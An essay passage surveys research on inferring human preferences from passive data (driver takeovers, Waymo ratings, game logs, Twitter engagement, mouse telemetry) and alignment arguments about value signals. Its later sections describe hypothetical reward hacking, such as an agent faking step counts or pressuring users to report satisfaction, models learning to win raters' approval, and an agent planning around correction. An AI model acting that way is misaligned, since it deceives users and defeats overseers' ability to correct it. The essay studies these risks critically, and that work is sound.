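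*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a later study of 96 robots, describes updating a shared policy with corrections recorded when people took control of several of them. A filter reduces the influence of actions around the moment a person takes control, because these can include hesitation and abrupt adjustments. This makes sense for teaching movements, but the hesitation may be evidence that the person wasn't sure the robot was doing anything wrong.

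### When nobody takes over

Doing nothing is also a choice when a person is watching. In the jigsaw example, a person who cares about the jigsaw lets the robot continue 5% of the time, compared with 88% for a person who doesn't. Doing nothing therefore favours "doesn't care" by about 19 to 1, which makes it stronger evidence than a press.

But suppose people look at the robot only half the time. Silence then favours "doesn't care" by only 1.8 to 1, because the person may have missed what was happening. A press still favours "cares" by 8 to 1, since inattention reduces presses by the same proportion in both groups. If nobody is in the room, silence is no evidence at all, but a robot that assumes its owner is attentive will still count it as 19 to 1 in favour of "doesn't care".

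Trust causes a different problem, because someone may do nothing when they expect the robot to lift its arm at the last second. Their inaction is evidence that they approve of the path they expected, which may not be the path the robot takes. Other people may want to intervene but feel unable to. If Zhang Li loses pay whenever her machine stops, she may let it sew a slightly crooked seam.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 cases in which drivers took over from driver-assistance systems in production cars in three Chinese cities. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. About 36% of the original takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, so they may show more about where the driver wanted to go than about how they wanted the car to behave.

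Drivers also took over too late or when there was no need. A model that copied them could learn to brake late. The researchers therefore created versions of each correction that started 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the car's own plans. They trained a second model to score these paths, treating the six seconds before a takeover as bad driving. A higher-scoring path could then replace the recorded one in those six seconds. The table shows how often each driving model passed automated checks, mainly for collisions, in reconstructions of real traffic.

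| Situation | Original model | Trained to copy the recordings | Trained on the improved paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All situations | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Copying drivers helped the model overall but made it slightly worse when another car cut in. The best version replaced only about a third of the paths recorded before takeovers. When the researchers loosened the rules and replaced 78%, the success rate fell by about two percentage points, which means many of the original recordings were worth keeping.

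Ren and colleagues also treat automated driving as an example to follow when the driver doesn't take over. That is reasonable if drivers are alert, but a driver looking at their phone would produce the same record. The tests measured safety, so they don't show whether passengers would like the ride.

### How raters judge recorded drives

Most driving logs contain no takeover. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that each recorded scene shows one path and doesn't score the alternatives. If a driver swerves around a fallen scooter, the log doesn't show whether braking would have been equally good or much worse.

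Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, asked people to supply some of this missing information. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 short drives through rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. For the drives Waymo uses to evaluate models, raters find the moment when the car has to make an important decision. Software proposes possible paths for the next five seconds, and the raters choose three and score them.

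Each rated path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and more if it has several problems. Any other path gets the same score as a rated path if it stays close to it. The further it strays, the lower its score, down to a minimum of 4.

By this measure, the recorded drives did well but not perfectly. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they scored an average of 8.13, and that a model trained to imitate recorded driving scored almost the same, 8.12. The researchers then trained the model further with fewer than 500 rated moments, which raised its score on a separate test from 7.91 to 7.99. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), this was still among the ten best published results in October 2026.

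The 8.13 score doesn't directly measure how well humans drive, because Waymo's recordings mix manual and automated driving, and the raters scored the proposed paths, not the recorded ones. A sensible manoeuvre that resembles none of the three proposed paths would get a low score.

Still, copying the recorded driver is different from driving the way raters prefer. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo, those whose paths were closer to the recorded ones tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak. One of the models that best matched the recordings scored lower than most of the others.

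The ratings also depend on Waymo's instructions to raters. Needless braking lowers a rating by a point because the instructions require it, though a nervous passenger might not mind it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such labels depend on raters' instructions and on how a scenario is presented to them.

### Players' routes and a designer's wishes

Game logs can record every button press, so a model doesn't have to infer a player's actions from video. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 9,875 hours of play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. Players start each match on a small island and leave by one of three launch pads. The researchers wanted a character that always used the same pad.

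The imitation model reached a pad in 56% of attempts and, like human players, used the middle one most often. After further training on 300 successful runs, split equally between the pads, it reached a pad 89% of the time and used all three more evenly. The further training made it better at leaving the island but did not steer it towards the designer's pad.

The researchers then used a script to compare pairs of attempts. The script ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad above those that didn't, and ranked faster successes above slower ones. A reward model trained on about 100 comparisons matched the script's rankings more than 90% of the time on new attempts, and the character learned to use the chosen pad consistently by practicing with this reward.

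The logs contained plenty of evidence about the players' behaviour. The players may have picked a pad because of where their opponents were, whereas the designer wanted a character with a fixed habit. More hours of play would have given a better picture of the players' choices without revealing the designer's preference. The experiment shows how to add a preference to an imitation model, but because a script made the comparisons, it does not show how well the method captures what real people want.

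### Clicks against stated preferences

Social media companies use telemetry from a huge number of small choices their users make. In 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether the system picked the tweets people said they wanted.

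Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by the ranking system and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from users' choices about whom to follow.

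The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made people feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets the system picked. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking, so a company looking only at behaviour would have concluded that the ranking gave people what they wanted.

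The choice framework suggests one explanation. Someone who stops at an angry tweet is choosing between reading on and scrolling past, yet the ranking system counts the few seconds they spend reading as evidence that they want more angry tweets. But they can want to finish reading the tweet and still want the site to show them fewer like it.

People's statements aren't a perfect guide either, since some people may give the answer that sounds more respectable. When Milli and colleagues simulated a ranking based on stated preferences, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's views.

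### What mouse movements add

Telemetry is more promising when developers check it against what people say. Only about 1% to 3% of chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most users move a mouse. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those movements reveal which answers people like.

Paid online workers asked chatbots about topics they had picked. In about half of the tasks, they saw answers from two language models side by side and said which they preferred. Software recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The researchers then trained models to predict the workers' preferences and used the predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, scored the new answers from 1 to 10.

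| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Gain in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own ratings | – | 0.11 |
| Predicted from the text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Predicted with gaze data | 61% | 0.11 |
| Predicted with mouse data | 63% | 0.35 |
| Predicted with mouse and gaze data | 64% | 0.19 |

The mouse-based predictions improved the answers about three times as much as the workers' own ratings did. Mouse data probably helps because people have to scroll through a long answer to read it, and those who like an answer tend to finish it. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but made the resulting answers worse, perhaps because the webcam estimates of gaze were noisy.

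This doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than ratings. The predictions came with a level of confidence, which the researchers used in training, while the ratings had none and were used with a slightly different training method. Chang and colleagues think this partly explains why the ratings did poorly. The evaluation also relied mostly on an AI judge. People checked only one of the eight models, on 30 questions, though they too favoured the version trained with mouse and gaze data over the one trained with predictions from text.

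The mouse data also depended on the ratings, because the prediction model learned what the movements meant from workers who had said which answer they preferred. Without those statements, it could not have determined whether someone lingered over a paragraph because it was useful or confusing.

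## Would weaker value signals in training data make AI systems behave worse?

Mouse data needed people's stated preferences to be useful, and whole AI systems may depend on people in a similar way. Post-training may work only if a model already has some idea of what people care about. The worry about passive capture then runs as follows:

1. A model learns concepts such as honesty, harm and good workmanship from material that people made.
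2. Later training links the model's behaviour to those concepts.
3. Passively captured data contains less of that material.
4. A model trained mostly on such data gives later training less to work with, so it behaves worse.

Carlsmith (2025), in the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, points out that natural selection couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. Today's models, by contrast, learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, from human writing, so later training can aim at those concepts. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks early understanding makes the motive more likely.

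### Does predicting people require a concept of what they want?

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether AI could end up pursuing human values without any special technique. The essay starts with a hypothetical simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values somewhere, but we would have no easy way to identify those values and tell a machine to pursue them. So besides predicting accurately, a model needs a simple internal representation of values that later training can use.

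Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will form a simple representation of human values. Wentworth reasons from trees, which many networks trained only to predict represent with a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, while the fact that it is a tree often does. A network with limited capacity therefore benefits from keeping that summary and dropping the details. Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions.

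This reasoning does not depend on text. If Zhang Li, the seamstress, stops her machine and looks at a crooked seam, the best prediction of the next minute depends on whether she wants it straight. A model that predicted hours of such footage well would need some representation of what she is trying to achieve.

But robot developers often set much easier prediction tasks. The Ego Guidance model, for example, predicts only about half a second ahead. It could do this well using little more than the position and speed of Zhang Li's hands, without any concept of a good seam. By contrast, a language model needs some idea of what people find unfair to predict the next sentence of a complaint letter. Longer predictions might force a video model to learn more about people's aims, but the robot experiments didn't test this.

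### From a concept to a motive

Even if the model has a usable concept of what people want, later training still has to make the model act on it. The ratings developers use for this are only a rough guide to people's wishes. Someone who checks a robot's work through a camera, for example, will approve of a room that merely looks tidy. The ratings therefore fit both "do what the person wants" and "do what gets approved".

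Wentworth hopes that a model with a ready-made concept of human values will use it as a shortcut and never learn the raters' habits. In a made-up example, suppose pretraining favours "do what the person wants" over "do what gets approved" by 10,000 to 1. Each predictable mistake by the raters, such as approving a room with clothes stuffed under the bed, shifts the odds towards "do what gets approved" by a factor of about 100. The odds are even after two mistakes, and after three they favour the wrong lesson by 100 to 1. If weaker value signals had left starting odds of only 100 to 1, one mistake would have made them even. Purely random mistakes would matter much less, because neither lesson predicts them.

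The ratings therefore have to be good enough to point towards human values, but too noisy for the model to learn how the raters decide. Wentworth says there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions, and puts the chance of success at 10–20% even if the model has a simple representation of values. Multiplying that by the earlier 70% gives 7–14%, roughly the essay's overall estimate of 10%. The long-term estimate is perhaps half that, because the first aligned systems would also have to build trustworthy successors.

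These are one person's rough guesses from 2020. If passive capture halved the chance that a model learns a simple representation of values, the overall estimate would halve too. But perfect training data would raise the estimate only to 10–20%, because most of Wentworth's doubt is about whether later training uses that representation.

The alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues supports part of the argument, but OpenAI found a weaker and less consistent effect. Neither study replaced text with footage.

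### Is human-like behaviour what we want?

In *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, Dearnaley argues that models trained on the web, books and video also learn to imitate human vices such as prejudice, deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training makes such behaviour less likely but doesn't remove it. Dearnaley cites a proof that a suitable prompt can bring back any behaviour the model is still capable of.

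This could make passive footage look safer. An hour of sewing footage contains few lies, so a model trained only on such footage would have little deception to imitate. Dearnaley rejects a more extreme version of this idea, a synthetic dataset in which everybody always acts for the good of all humanity, because the resulting model would have seen no real human behavior. When it encountered real people, it might misunderstand them, treat them as impostors or try to change their nature.

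Dearnaley would instead show people as they are and have an AI narrator explain what is wrong whenever they behave badly. Minder and colleagues later added similar reflections to training text. A household robot also needs to know how people behave badly. When a stranger claims to own the bicycle in the hall and asks the robot to unlock it, the robot is safer if it has learned that people sometimes lie.

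Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs human-like motives. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will produce strange, inhuman drives that lead powerful systems to disaster. Carlsmith agrees that AI motives will probably be somewhat alien, and that this would be fatal in a system meant to reshape the world according to its own long-term goals. But Carlsmith argues that developers can aim for the easier goal of an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to deceive people or resist being shut down. Such an AI could behave this way for odd reasons, just as image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses even though some altered pictures fool them that wouldn't fool a person.

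On this view, weaker value signals needn't make a system dangerous, but they could make it harder to predict. Carlsmith concedes that people will find it harder to foresee how an alien motive applies in a new situation. For example, a robot might stop near people only because moving bodies disturb its view of the task. It would seem considerate, but it might not stop for someone lying still on the floor. Carlsmith also calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives extremely dangerous, and wants to move away from such systems quickly if anyone has to use them.

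### Learning from consequences instead of people

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that human data of every kind will become less important as AI agents come to learn mostly from what happens when they act. At present, an expert might read a chatbot's health advice and judge whether it sounds good. Silver and Sutton would rather use what they call grounded rewards, which are based on results such as the user's sleep and resting heart rate. People can supply these rewards too, for instance by saying whether a cake made from the agent's recipe tasted good.

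The user would still set the goal. If someone asked to get fitter, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the person's later satisfaction would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning. Silver and Sutton say that people would have fewer chances to intervene and might find such agents harder to interpret. But they also say that an agent could detect that it was causing distress, and that people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage, though they don't claim that this guarantees alignment.

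In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) thinks the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's recorded steps could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user to say they are satisfied. Choosing flexibly between reward functions doesn't help if they all reward something dangerous. Developers can fix such problems by trial and error today, but a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it.

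Byrnes also gives a reason why stronger value signals might not help. Suppose an agent sees a man join a queue and get ice cream. The agent learns that the man wanted ice cream and that queueing is how to get it, but this gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Most people have an innate desire to fit in and be kind, so watching others affects what they want. An agent has no such desire unless its reward function creates one, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write that reward function.

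Language models are different because they learn by imitation. Pretraining makes a model more likely to write whichever word a person wrote next, so it picks up human tendencies even when there is no reason to copy them.

Robots can learn to imitate people, as the HumanScale model learned to copy hand movements, or they can use footage only to learn how the world works and then plan to maximise a reward. A robot that imitates may pick up a worker's habit of slowing down near a child, but not if filters cut every clip with a child in it. A robot that plans would learn from the same clips that people slow down near children, but that knowledge alone wouldn't make it slow down. Missing value signals should therefore affect conduct most directly in robots that imitate.

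Byrnes's argument is about future agents much more capable than today's robots, and part of it depends on how developers will specify rewards. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes stresses that people write reward functions in code, not natural language. That distinction is becoming less clear. Wu and colleagues, for example, built robot reward models from a vision-language model, which can interpret a written task. Byrnes would answer that an agent can also exploit a learned reward model's mistakes.

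### An agent that learned when someone was angry

A small experiment shows how an agent can learn about preferences without adopting them. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained agents to collect apples in a simple grid world with a simulated human. If an agent took too many apples, the human got angry and started taking them back. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but running the fence reduced its reward at every step. To do well, the agent had to switch the fence on just before the human became angry.

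Wichers then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to tell whether the human was content. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier used | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's internal activity | 0.93 |
| The single most informative unit in the agent's network | 0.88 |
| The raw image of the scene | 0.80 |
| Internal activity of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
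| A compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The agent had learned the human's preferences from experience, without any human-made data, because its reward depended on them. When the human's anger didn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent's internal activity was no better a guide to those preferences than the picture was. This suggests that a model learns what people want when its task requires it to, and that having people in view may not be enough.

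The agent used what it learned to keep an angry human away from the apples. Wichers suggests extracting the learned preferences and using them as a new reward function, but leaves that for later work. The simulated human had only one thing to be angry about, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with real people, whose wishes conflict and change.

### Adding values after pretraining

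The main reply to the worry is that footage doesn't have to supply the values, because a world model only predicts and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a second model on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the scene changes when the robot's arm moves. Neither stage included a reward for completing a task.

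As with VIP, a person sets the robot a task by supplying a picture of the result. The planner then looks for

the actions that minimise the distance between the predicted view and the goal picture

It starts on the best sequence it finds, looks at the new view and plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories used this method to pick up and place objects, although none of the training data came from either one.

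Most of the values therefore come from the person who supplies the picture. The planner would work towards a picture of a knife in a toddler's hand just as it works towards one of a cup on a shelf. A picture also does little to constrain how the planner reaches the goal. If the arm can reach the cup either by going around someone's hand or by pushing the hand aside, both routes can end in the same view.

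A developer could add a penalty for hurting or upsetting people, but the planner could apply it only if something in the system represented pain or distress. The reply therefore doesn't answer this part of the original worry. People can choose the goal later, but they can't easily define it in terms of something the model has never learned to represent.

Language models already represent much of this, which makes it easier to teach them values in words. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its Claude models. It replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. An explanation of why deception is wrong would be of little use to a model trained only on silent video.

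In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated robot constitutions from ordinary images recorded by robots and by people wearing head cameras. One AI model suggested an addition that would make the scene dangerous, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene and a rule to prevent the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

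Software combined thousands of these rules into constitutions, and an automatic process improved them by inventing cases in which a rule fails and then amending the rule. This raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or with no constitution. Longer, more prescriptive constitutions also held up better when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. Detailed rules can therefore make up for some weakness in the model's underlying values, although the model still has to understand the rules.

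The scenes came from everyday footage, but the dangers came from AI models and written injury reports. Accidents are too rare for ordinary recording to capture many. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023, or about one for every 30,000 hours a person is awake. At that rate, the 100,405 hours of Egocentric-100K would contain about three injuries, fewer than a hospital can record in a morning.

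### What if footage crowds out the language?

Many robot models begin as language models and inherit what those models learned from text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a robot reasoning model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained on the same data plus data about physical tasks. The robot model complies with Google's policies on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does, so training a model for robots doesn't have to erase the behavior it learned earlier. But those policies mostly concern what a model writes, and the company doesn't say how much data it added.

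Further training can weaken a model's safety training. Even the school mathematics that Maini and colleagues used tends to do this, and years of factory video might have a larger effect. To find out, a developer could train several copies of a model with increasing shares of footage, give them all the same post-training, and measure both how they treat people and how well they perform tasks such as folding towels.

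Developers can also protect the language part by keeping it separate from the part that controls movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the reasoning model as a high-level brain that plans a task while another model controls the movements. More footage could then improve the movement model without changing the reasoning model.

However, the action model also makes some decisions that affect people. The high-level model may correctly decide to pass someone a knife, but the action model may then hold it out blade first. Action models can have some language training too. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one based on the company's Gemma models. But HumanScale and Open-HumanWAM started from a general video generator, which has probably learned much less than a language model about why people object to things.

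Some robot safety measures don't depend on values. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about the consequences of an action to a separate system that prevents collisions. A collision sensor can stop a robot's arm without any concept of harm, but it won't stop the arm from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

### Judging proper conduct in video

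*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell what a person in a first-person video should do next. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips from Ego4D, with answers proposed by AI models and checked by people. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. The best answer is for the camera wearer to reach dry ground first and help from there, rather than step straight in or keep a safe distance. A model scores only if it chooses both the best action and the best reason for it.

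| Who answered | Both choices correct |
|---|---|
| People | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the video | 53.7% |
| o3-mini, with a written description of the scene | 41.5% |
| The same option every time | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the video | 22.1% |

These scores date from June 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap has probably narrowed. The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than the size of the gap. In a sample of 100 tasks, more than 70% of the errors came from poor judgement about norms, and less than 25% from misreading the video.

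Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of people working out how to behave in a physical situation. If so, curated content may be the weaker source for this kind of value. People seldom write about standing aside for someone with a heavy box, but a head camera records it. Giving a model similar examples from the benchmark raised its score by about 10% on new questions and nearly doubled it on robot videos. Those examples included answers that people had checked, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn the norms from raw footage.

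A related weakness appeared in ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the robot tests that began with the work on constitutions. Jindal and colleagues used real injury reports to write short scenarios and generate realistic videos. Leading models from September 2025 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. With video, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27% lower and GPT-5's was 40% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped less.

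The models had evidently learned from text that, for instance, a toddler shouldn't swallow a grandparent's pills, but they were worse at noticing when something like this was about to happen in front of them. Training on more video could help a model recognise situations in which its existing values apply, even if the video contained few new value signals. Jindal and colleagues suspect that the models differed so much because some had trained on more video than others, but didn't vary the training data to check.

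The models also had trouble applying rules about a robot's own body. For example, a model told that the robot couldn't lift more than 20 kilograms might still point to a heavier object when asked what the robot could pick up. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The researchers then post-trained models to reason about such limits before answering, and these models did better than all the leading ones. This is good evidence that developers can add some safety late in training. It is weaker evidence about values, because a weight limit is easy to state and uncontroversial.

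Late training doesn't always add much. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google also post-trained its first robot reasoning models on ASIMOV questions. On questions about visual scenes and injury reports, the models performed about as well as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash, so most of the understanding probably predated the robot training.

In July 2026, Google introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts which tasks are possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and had it resume work once the area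 was clear.

A simple person detector could pass that last test without representing anything about what people want. Testing whether a robot asks for help at the right moment could reveal more. A robot that asks before throwing out a child's broken toy needs some idea that the toy might matter to somebody, even though it looks like rubbish.
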